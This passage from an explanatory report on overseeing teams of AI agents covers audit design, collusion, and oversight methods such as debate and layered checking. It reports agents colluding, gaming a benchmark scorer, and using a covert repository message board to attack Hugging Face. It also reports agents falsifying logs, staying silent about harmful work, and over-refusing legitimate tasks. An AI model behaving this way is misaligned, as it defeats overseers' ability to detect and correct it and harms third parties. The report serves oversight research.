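With $B = 1$ and $D = 1.5$, this equals $-0.5p$. Any reduction in silence now raises the reward, so the trap is gone even though all the agents still share one policy.

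### Results with small neural networks

Casheekar and Tangirala tested the theory on 24 randomly generated patterns of witnesses, each with 64 agents, 128 tasks, and either four or eight witnesses per task. The agents met eight recurring situations. All tasks were unsafe in four of them and legitimate in the other four, and the agents had to learn from the rewards which were which. A team that reported everything would therefore also fail.

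Before audits began, the agents trained until each reported less than once in 60,000 decisions. They then continued training under audits with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from sampled actions rather than the exact slope in the theory. A run counted as a full recovery if, near the end of training, fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went ahead.

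The main comparison was between blocks that separated each task's witnesses and blocks of the same sizes with the agents shuffled. Both had the same audits. The table shows the results for these and several other arrangements at the same audit budget.

| Policies and audits | Unsafe tasks that went ahead | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Separated witnesses, audits placed by the elimination condition | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
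| Shuffled blocks, same audits | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| Shuffled blocks, audits redesigned for them | 77.23% | 0 of 48 |
| Separated witnesses, equal audits for every agent | 99.95% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared policy, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared policy, common draw | under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points (95% interval 21.03 to 45.13), but about half of the unsafe tasks still went ahead. Eight of the nine full recoveries were on patterns in which neighbouring agents in a ring witnessed the same tasks. Excluding these ring patterns, the reduction was 25.70 points, and only one of the 36 remaining runs recovered fully.

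The comparison also favoured the separated blocks, because Casheekar and Tangirala had designed the audits for those blocks. When they redesigned the audits for the shuffled blocks, the advantage narrowed to 26.03 points. After they also doubled both budgets, it fell to 4.78 points, with an interval that included zero. Separating witnesses therefore seems most useful when audits are scarce, and even then the benefit varied a lot between patterns.

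The case for placing audits carefully is stronger. On 24 new patterns, with eight runs each, Casheekar and Tangirala kept the witnesses separated and changed only which agents the auditor checked. One plan followed the elimination condition. The other maximized the lowest ratio of deterrence to benefit across all coalitions of agents that might stay silent together. Both plans had the same budget and total deterrence. Unsafe tasks went ahead 57.41% of the time under the first plan and 99.62% under the second, a difference of 42.22 percentage points before rounding.

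Several plans could tie for the best coalition ratio, so Casheekar and Tangirala also compared two of the tied plans. Under the plan chosen with the elimination condition, 58.02% of unsafe tasks went ahead, compared with 99.98% under the plan that spread audits most evenly. The plans also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the condition caused the difference. At four times the budget, the original two plans differed by only 1.12 points, which could have been due to chance.

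Runs that met the condition often failed to recover fully. In the first set of patterns, 10 of the 78 runs that met it in every unsafe situation recovered at the original budget, and 129 of 186 did at four times the budget. None of the 330 runs that failed it recovered at one, two or four times the budget. Progress was probably slow partly because silent teams rarely try reporting. At the start, a typical batch of 512 rounds had an 82% chance of containing no reports of an unsafe task, leaving no such reports to learn from. In a subset of 24 runs with separated witnesses, training four times as long raised full recoveries from 8 to 14.

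Stronger audits can also lead agents to stop legitimate work. In one test, Casheekar and Tangirala reset the agents to stay silent 95% of the time and quadrupled the budget. With audits placed by the elimination condition, almost no unsafe tasks went ahead, but in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task, the agents stopped nearly all the legitimate work too. The fines applied only in unsafe situations, and the experiment doesn't show why reporting spread to legitimate tasks.

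The common draw gave the best results by far, but besides changing the shape of the reward, it left PPO only two joint actions to explore and increased the scale of its updates. It would be hard to copy outside the game because every agent must see the same thing and have the same chance of reporting. Agents working on different parts of a project usually see different things. The team also acts as a unit, so it couldn't stop one unsafe task without stopping legitimate ones too.

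### From the game to real agents

The networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer of 32 units and made one decision per round. Casheekar and Tangirala haven't tested the results on deployed teams of AI agents. Separate policies would require training separate copies of a model, which an organisation that runs all 48 agents on the same weights may not want to do. Giving the agents different roles in their instructions is closer to another arrangement in the study, in which one network received each agent's identity as an input. With that network, 88.93% of unsafe tasks went ahead at the original budget and no run recovered fully.

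The auditor in the game knows which situations are unsafe and can always verify that an agent stayed silent. A human reviewer would have to establish from a log that the agent came across the unsafe work and had enough information to recognise it. That could take much longer than an hour, and an agent that honestly missed the problem might look the same as one that hid it.

The auditor also needs to know who witnessed each task. When Casheekar and Tangirala designed the blocks and audits with the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead rose from 51.20% to 66.45%. An overseer could list the witnesses from file access and message logs, but only if those logs are complete.

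Finally, the agents in the game can't send each other messages, so they can't warn each other about an unsafe task, agree to keep quiet about it, or find out which agents the auditor has checked.

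## Planning for agents that coordinate

Most working teams of agents can send messages because they have to divide the work. If a reviewer finds that two coders in one group both approved code without running its tests, there are several possible explanations. A third agent may have already run the tests and told the coders, so they saved time by cooperating. The coders may run on the same weights and share a tendency to skip slow tests, even with no information about each other's actions. Or they may have agreed to approve each other's code unread. Only this agreement is *collusion*, coordination among agents that raises their reward and harms the overseer's interests.

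Records can help tell these cases apart. A habit that comes from shared weights should appear in groups that have no contact with each other, and continue if the overseer cuts the message channel. Cooperation and collusion both tend to leave messages, but after real cooperation the third agent's log will contain the test run. An empty message log doesn't rule out collusion, though. UK AISI warns that AI agents might coordinate without communicating, and might choose actions that people wouldn't expect. It also thinks they may be better than people at making credible promises, because an agent may be able to show others its code or its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

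### Side agreements and mutual observation

An overseer may want to reward agents by comparing them, because a comparison cancels out whatever affects them all, such as a strict reviewer. Suppose each of two agents loses 1 point by working, and the one with the better review wins 3 points. If they tie, each has an equal chance of winning. If both work, each nets 0.5 points on average. If only one works, it nets 2 points and the other gets nothing. If neither works, each gets 1.5 points on average. An agent is therefore half a point better off working, whatever the other does.

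Now suppose the two agents agree beforehand to split the prize equally. Each receives 1.5 points whatever the reviewer finds, so neither has a reason to work, and the overseer still awards 3 points. The agents don't need to see each other's effort, because the agreement depends only on the prize. In *Regulating Trade Among Agents* (1990), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that side agreements based only on results hurt the principal (here, the overseer), because the agents use them to cancel the incentives created by comparing their results.

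AI agents can't usually hand over part of a training reward, but a trainer can create the same problem by accident. If the trainer credits each agent with the pair's combined reward, the prize adds 3 points to that total whichever agent wins it. Training can then raise the total only by reducing the deduction for effort, so it favours agents that do nothing.

Agreements can also help the overseer. In the earlier example, eight agents with equal shares of the group's output all skip their checks and gain nothing. If they can see who checks and can make binding agreements, they will all agree to check, since each then nets 3 points. Hideshi Itoh showed in *Coalitions, Incentives, and Risk Sharing* (1993) that a principal can benefit from such agreements when agents observe each other's effort. An overseer who expects agents to make deals therefore has a reason to reward joint results instead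 of performance relative to other agents. However, the joint score has to measure the right thing, because the agents could just as easily agree to inflate it.

Mutual observation can matter even if agents agree on nothing. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, model agents who work one after another. Each agent sees any given earlier colleague's effort with probability $q$, but the principal never learns what it saw. The principal can also buy its own signal about agent $j$, which is correct with probability $\pi_j$. The cheapest contract pays the agent only if the project succeeds and the signal is good. The expected payment is then

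$$\frac{\pi_j P\,e_j}{\pi_j P-(1-\pi_j)\,Q_j},$$

where $e_j$ is the agent's effort cost, $P$ is the chance of success if everyone works, and $Q_j$ is the chance of success if agent $j$ shirks and the later agents react to what they see.

Suppose a project with two agents succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 40% if one works and 20% if neither does. The work is complementary, meaning that each agent's effort adds more when the other also works. If the second agent sees the first one shirk, its own effort is no longer worth the cost, so it shirks too. The first agent's shirking therefore lowers the chance of success more when the second can see it, so a smaller payment is enough to motivate the first agent. The table gives the expected payments when effort costs 1 point. A signal with 50% accuracy is the same as no monitoring.

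| | Second agent never sees the first ($q=0$) | Sees it half the time | Always sees it ($q=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to first agent, no monitoring | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Payment to first agent, 80% accurate signal | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Saving from monitoring the first agent | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Saving from monitoring the second agent | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Peer observation replaces some of the principal's monitoring of the first agent but none of its monitoring of the second, because no later agent is there to observe the second. Gershkov and Winter show that when the agents' work is complementary, a principal who monitors one agent should also monitor all the agents after it.

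The result changes if the agents' efforts can substitute for each other, as when two testers run the same test. A tester who sees the other skip the test has more reason to run it. The possibility of being seen by the other therefore doesn't deter a tester from skipping, and the best amount of monitoring doesn't depend on what the agents can observe.

Gershkov and Winter's argument is a reason to review the later agents when agents build on each other's work and can read each other's logs. Azevedo advises correcting the earlier agent first, because he wants to stop faults from spreading, whereas Gershkov and Winter want to motivate effort. The argument for reviewing later agents also depends on agents responding to a colleague's shirking by shirking themselves. A helpful AI agent might do the missing work instead, which would improve the product but remove the threat that kept the first agent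 working.

### A team trained on one reward

Zarov and colleagues trained the Avalon-M1 agents on one collective reward, and the agents can read each other's full logs. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Each task had a time limit, so teams could gain by working in parallel. The limit rose during training from two hours to just over five.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model did better as a team of up to eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the team scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, the team scored 41.6% and the single agent 48.3%.

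Much of the team's advantage came from using more computation. Zarov and colleagues also had a single agent work until it had written as many tokens as the team. On the benchmarks where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, this agent achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain but took about three times as long.

Teams also checked their own work more as training went on. The share of runs with at least one peer review, a message that evaluates a teammate's work and gives a verdict, rose from 40% to 67%. The share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But in software teams with a lead engineer, the chief executive inspected the other specialists' logs 89% less than in comparable teams without a lead. A human reviewer could learn a lot from the lead's log, though faults the lead missed might get little attention from anyone else.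 Zarov and colleagues haven't established how much peer review contributed to the teams' performance.

The shared reward also didn't make the agents dependable cooperators in other settings. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common pool, average contributions fell from 81% of the agents' endowments at step 100 to 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half. When the agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

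Three further scenarios tested whether the agents would take part in something harmful and whether they would report it to people outside the team. Each scenario had 30 runs at each of ten points in training.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
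| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent did it | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

Reporting fell and stayed low in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the safety report scenario, it fell and then recovered, so the rate at step 200 was not significantly different from the rate at step 50. For most of training, the agents still recognised they could report the problem. In at least 97% of cyberattack runs up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the people in charge of the evaluation, but this had fallen to 70% by step 200.

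An overseer who counts reports from such a team could wrongly take a lack of reports as a sign of safety. The agents also refused to take the harmful action themselves, so a test of only their own conduct would have shown almost no change.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the collective reward caused the decline or ordinary reinforcement learning would have too. They also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had more alternatives to reporting.

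Training without credit assignment also has limits. Each update needed a large batch of tasks, which grew from 200 task groups to as many as 900, and Zarov and colleagues think even that was too small for their setting. Long tasks, several agents and many kinds of task each make the training signal noisier. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether one undivided reward would be enough to train hundreds of agents.

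### The same model alone and in a team

Agents can behave differently in a team even if they weren't trained together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team running the same model on the same jobs. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its Claude models.

In ten of the twelve scenarios, the task was to write a consulting proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. These ten scenarios were each based on a case in which a US regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. In the other two, the task was to write software. One program recommended news articles, and misinformation attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating fewer patients saved money but missed more cases.

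Shen and colleagues gave each result a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. Language models graded the proposals, judging ethics by Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the software ran on test data. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
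| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the older model, teams did better for the business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Part of the ethics gap in the consulting setting arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Leaving out refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human annotators who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also scored teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

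With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but its single agents already had low ethics scores. The result is therefore a warning that teams can differ from single agents, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

Judging by the logs, the difference seems to have come from how the agents worked together. Managers split the job into narrow tasks, and constraints they didn't write into a task tended to disappear. Some agents in the consulting teams raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced version itself but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

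*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) followed this up by testing remedies. Its software teams had one manager and eight coders, all on the same model. In the sepsis task, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. An overseer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of a team on another task.

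Peer review didn't reliably help, whether the manager, the coders or separate reviewers did it, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The rise in peer review in Avalon-M1's teams is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with the ordinary team, 15 points higher with a written safety specification from the manager, and 32 points higher with both. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6.

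Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the ordinary team. The difference fell to 4 points after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. However, a language model labelled these behaviours from the logs with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The explanation was also weaker in the news task.

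Some faults are hard to find in the eight coders' individual logs. For example, each coder may have completed its own part correctly, but nobody tested the finished program. A reviewer who reads two of the logs would then find nothing wrong.

### Agents that should have been isolated

In July 2026, many agents coordinated even though they had separate tasks and no shared reward. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under reduced safeguards communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

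Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal repository. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

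Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

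Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. A model in which each agent maximises its own score would not predict this. Separate rewards may therefore give an overseer little protection against coordination.

Agents also organised through the board. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A reviewer reading those nine logs separately might see only small technical jobs, but would learn their purpose from the messages.

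The attack would have been easy to find in some ways. If there were 20,000 agents in total, a reviewer who read 12 logs at random would have had about a 52% chance of picking at least one agent that used the board, and that log could have led them to the rest. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and agents turned to Hugging Face in large numbers early on 11 July. A daily check of traffic through the shared repository would have run at least twice between those times. But to run that check, the overseer would have had to realize that agents could use a software repository to communicate.

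Logs can also be wrong. Agents learned to make a log show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the logs that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Reviewers need a command record that the agents can't alter.

A warning sign is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for released products would have detected the incident, and it commits to more monitoring of models' chains of thought.

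The outside evidence has limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Dividing the hours when agents can communicate

These findings suggest several changes to a review plan, but researchers have tested few of them.

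| Step | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Treat agents that can communicate as one unit of risk | The July incident, which was not an experiment | Whether this catches more problems per review hour |
| Reserve hours for messages and handovers | Failures that Shen and colleagues found in team logs | Whether human reviewers would notice such failures in time |
| Make one agent responsible for the whole product's safety | Experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues with Claude models | Other developers' models and longer projects |
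| Vary the reviewers | Theory from Baldenius and colleagues | Any trial with AI agents |
| Vary the models | Less correlated errors on estimation questions | Whether mixed teams collude less |
| Watch for errors that move together | Measurements on shared test questions | Use as a warning sign in working groups |

When an overseer treats agents as one unit, that unit should contain all the agents that can exchange information, including through shared files and software repositories. If the six groups in the running example share a file system, all 48 agents belong to one unit, even though each group receives its own score. When a reviewer finds signs of coordination in one log, the overseer should hold back the whole unit's work until someone has checked the agents that were in contact. The overseer should also wait until the work is finished before choosing which logs to review, because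 an agent that learns of a review can warn the others.

Reading messages leaves reviewers less time for individual logs. With 12 hours a day, they can read two logs in each group, or one log and an hour of the group's messages and handovers. The table compares the two plans when some members of a group hide a fault together. The assumptions are that reading any involved agent's log reveals the fault, and that reading messages for an hour reveals it 60% of the time if at least two agents are involved.

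| Agents involved, out of eight | Chance of discovery with two logs | Chance with one log and one hour of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | 79% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Reading messages helps most when only a few agents coordinate, because if the whole group is involved, any one log is enough to reveal it. Reviewers who read messages catch only half as many faults by agents acting alone, though. The 60% figure is invented, but even at 30% the message plan would do slightly better when two agents are involved. With four, it would need at least 57%.

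Reading the 70,000 messages and files in the July incident at ten seconds each would have taken about 194 hours, so reviewers with an hour would have to sample or search them. Handovers between agents are usually shorter. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, a reviewer could have found the missing constraints before the coders started by comparing the original instructions with the tasks the manager wrote.

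Baldenius and colleagues argue for using several reviewers per agent because reviewers make errors. Coordination may be another reason, since agents that keep memories or undergo more training could learn what a particular reviewer overlooks and tell each other. Mixing models also seems sensible, though it may not prevent coordination. The agents on the July message board ran on more than one OpenAI model and still worked together. UK AISI lists as an open question what kind of independence models need to monitor each other.

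On days when reviewers read two logs per group, they can check whether teammates' errors tend to occur together without spending more hours. Suppose each agent's work has a 10% chance of a fault, and reviewers examine 120 pairs of teammates over 20 such days. The expected number of pairs in which both agents' work is faulty is 1.2 if faults are independent and 6.6 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Six or more such pairs would be very unlikely if faults were independent and would justify a closer look, provided the overseer has allowed for some groups having higher fault rates than others.

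To narrow down the cause of a high count of coinciding faults, the overseer can compare teammates with agents in other groups that run the same model but have no contact with them. If faults also coincide across those groups, the shared weights or a fault in the common instructions are likely causes, and reviewers should sample the same kind of work in every group. If faults coincide only among teammates, the cause could be a difficult project or coordination, and reviewers should spend their hours on that group's messages.

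## Extending human review with AI assistance and layers

In every plan so far, a person has needed an hour to review one agent's work. AI systems could shorten that hour by pointing reviewers to likely faults, but a shorter review may also miss more. Suppose an unaided review takes $h$ hours and catches a share $c$ of the faults, while an assisted review takes $h'$ hours and catches $c'$. Assistance finds more faults per hour if

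$$\frac{c'}{c} > \frac{h'}{h}.$$

The table applies this to four methods in the running example, where unaided reviewers cover 12 agents a day. The review times are invented, and the last column assumes that an unaided review catches every fault.

| Method | What the person examines | What AI systems do | Minutes per agent | Agents covered in 12 hours | Faults it must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
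| Critique | The work and a list of suspected faults | Write the list | 30 | 24 | 50% |
| Debate | Opposing arguments about the work | Argue each side | 20 | 36 | 33% |
| Step-level review | The steps most likely to be wrong | Rank the steps | 15 | 48 | 25% |
| Recursive reward modelling | Results of checks by AI assistants | Carry out the checks, after training on people's judgements of easier work | 15 | 48 | 25% |

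### Critiques

AI critiques have been tested at scale in scientific peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, whose organisers surveyed authors and reviewers about the human and AI reviews. Across 5,834 responses, they preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. When researchers inserted errors into published papers, the system also caught more of them than an ordinary language model did. However, it misread some equations and tables, struggled to rank problems by importance and wrote more than readers wanted. A reviewer with 30 minutes per agent would lose much of the time such critiques save by having to sort through a long list of problems in no useful order.

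An AI critique can also pull every reviewer towards the same verdict. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little evidence that the critique narrowed the ratings, but an overseer could guard against this effect by having reviewers record a verdict before they read the critique.

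Critiques work only if people can verify the claims in them. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 5% and 10%, up to 15% of false claims could survive a round of checking. Further rounds reduce this only if the person doesn't repeat the same mistake.

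### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems each gain by exposing the other's errors, so the judge can concentrate on the points in dispute. This works only if false claims are easier to expose than to defend and the debaters do not collude.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. It recorded their beliefs beforehand so that debate wouldn't get credit for answers they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this second increase as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the p-value was 1.0, which doesn't support a real gain. When weaker language models acted as judges, results ranged from significant improvements to declines, so replacing the human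 judge with a cheap model would be risky.

Suppose a person judging debates about agents' work was right 57.6% of the time, whether the work was faulty or sound. If 10% of the work was faulty, a person judging 36 debates a day would catch about two faults, compared with 1.2 from 12 unaided reviews, but would also reject about 14 pieces of sound work. Debate might therefore help in choosing which work to review in full, but those reviews would use up the hours it saved.

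The best format may depend on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest AI judges but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

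### Steps and recursive assistance

Outcome review checks whether the finished work is right, while step-level review examines each step to find where an error occurred. Overman and Bayati cite work by Lightman and colleagues in which training models with feedback on each step of mathematical reasoning worked better than training them with feedback on the final answer alone.

In the running example, AI could mark a quarter of the steps in each log for a person to read. If the marked steps include the faulty one 80% of the time, the person would catch 80% of such faults across all 48 agents in 12 hours. With steps chosen at random, the person would catch 25%, the same as by reading 12 complete logs, so any benefit depends on how well the AI ranks the steps. The person must also be able to judge a step without reading the rest of the log. If an agent skips a test, the log contains no faulty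 step to mark, so the AI would need a list of the steps that should be there.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds assistance in stages. People judge simple work, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers use the reward model to train assistants that help people judge harder work, and the process repeats. The number of human hours needn't grow with the difficulty of the work, but each stage has to keep rewarding what the earlier judgements were meant to reward. If each stage keeps 90% of correct judgements correct and errors never cancel out, about 73% are still correct after three stages.

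According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed when each supervises a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

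### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some work is too broad for any one reviewer. A security engineer, for example, may be able to tell that a fault isn't in the security code without knowing where it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose an AI tool reads the logs of failed products and names one of four components as the source of each fault. For each failure, the overseer picks one of four specialists at random and asks whether the fault is in that specialist's component. If the specialist says yes, the faulty component is identified. Because the choice is random, a no is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong answers.

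Let $A$ be the tool's accuracy. When the tool is right, it never names the component that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it avoids that component two times in three. The share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out component is therefore

$$q = A+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 3q-2.$$

If the tool names the ruled-out component in 10 of 100 cases, $q$ is 0.9 and its accuracy is 70%. With $K$ possible answers, the estimator and its variance from $n$ such cases are

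$$\hat A = (K-1)\hat q-(K-2), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n}.$$

Matching the precision of complete answers takes $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many cases, or about 3.9 times in the example. That doesn't save specialists any time, because asking three specialists about the same fault would always settle it. Once the overseer also uses the yes answers, the method needs about as many questions as asking specialists in turn until one finds the fault. Its advantage is that each case needs only one specialist, and nobody has to understand the whole product.

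Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on multiple-choice questions, mostly with the small model GPT-5-nano. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the model answered 77.97% of the full set correctly. The table shows estimates from samples of that test and of two classification tasks, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Labels used | MMLU-Pro | Medical abstracts | Financial reports, 16 industries |
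|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | 78.3% (2.4) | 70.4% (1.0) | 19.4% (7.1) |
| Ruled-out answers only | 77.0% (8.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 10.8% (16.5) |
| Both, weighted by precision | 78.0% (1.8) | 69.7% (0.7) | 18.0% (6.5) |

In the first column, the ruled-out estimate uses as many labels as the complete one. In the other two columns it uses $K-1$ times as many, and it is still very noisy with 16 industries. The formula multiplies any error in $\hat q$ by $K-1$, so with 16 industries, if careless specialists shifted $\hat q$ by one percentage point, the accuracy estimate would move by 15 points.

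Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide an automated search for better agent workflows, which outperformed hand-designed workflows on three tests. However, they reported the better of two scoring variants for each search method. No specialists took part in any of the tests. They generated the ruled-out answers from known correct ones, so the results support the mathematics but don't measure how reliably specialists would answer.

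### Layers of checking

Another way to extend human review is to check a few agents and use their findings to check the rest. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) models this for human workers. Each task has an answer, A or B. Two tasks have the same answer with probability $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the tasks become less alike. An agent that works learns its own answer at a cost of $c$, and one that shirks can only guess. The principal knows the answer to just one reference task.

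The principal pays an agent when its answer matches its checker's. Working raises the chance of a match from $1/2$ to $(1+r)/2$, so the smallest sufficient bonus is $2c/r$, and the expected payment is

$$c\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Suppose $c = 1$. If $r = 0.5$ between the reference task and agent 1's task, and also between agent 1's task and agent 2's task, then $r = 0.25$ between the reference task and agent 2's task.

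| Who checks whom | Expected payments | Can both agents shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal checks both | 8 | No |
| Principal checks agent 2, then both check agent 1 | 7.25 | No |
| Principal checks agent 1, who checks agent 2 | 6 | No |
| Principal checks agent 1, and the agents check each other | 5.25 | Yes |

Mutual checking is cheapest because it uses the most information, but it fails if the agents doubt each other. If one agent guesses, matching its answer no longer rewards the other enough for working. Ichihashi and colleagues prove that, when the principal requires everyone to work in every case, a chain is cheapest for any number of agents. The chain starts with the agent whose task is closest to the principal's expertise and continues in order of distance.

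In the running example, a person could spend one hour per group working out a reference answer for the first agent's task. Each agent would then serve as the check on the next. This would take six hours a day and reach all 48 agents. If neighbouring tasks have $r = 0.5$, the bonuses for a group of eight would total 24 points on average. Comparing each agent directly with the reference answer would raise that average to 518, because the eighth agent's task has almost nothing in common with the first's.

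The model assumes that the reference answer is always correct. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time and the first agent's bonus stays at 4 points. The agent's chance of a match when it works falls from 75% to 70%, so working raises its bonus by only 0.8 points on average, less than the 1 point it loses to effort. It therefore shirks and guesses. The second agent matches that guess half the time whether or not it works, so it shirks too, and so do the other six. Raising the first agent's bonus to just over 5 points keeps all eight working, and the other seven bonuses can stay the same.

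A larger bonus doesn't correct a bias. Suppose reviewers consistently accept code that lacks a security test. Unlike the agents in the model, AI agents may learn to predict what their checkers will accept. The first agent then earns its bonus by accepting such code, the second by agreeing with the first, and so on through the group. Without layers, review would spread the same bias to only 12 agents a day.

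Random errors can also accumulate if agents learn their standards from their checkers. If each link has a 10% chance of reversing the standard, the first agent has the right standard 90% of the time, the second 82% and the eighth only 58%. A flatter arrangement would use all 12 hours to review two agents in each group. Each of these would check three teammates, so no agent would be more than two links from a person.

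Chains work best when neighbouring tasks are similar, but similar tasks produce less new knowledge. Ichihashi and colleagues solve this by rarely and secretly assigning two agents the same task, and giving them a large bonus if they agree. In their two-agent case, the bonus is about $4c/p$, where $p$ is the chance of a duplicate assignment. A 2% chance requires a bonus of 200 points. Agents that share files might notice the duplication, and copies of one model might agree on the same wrong answer. Ichihashi and colleagues also assume that agents don't collude, for example by bribing their checkers.

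### Letting agents ask for review

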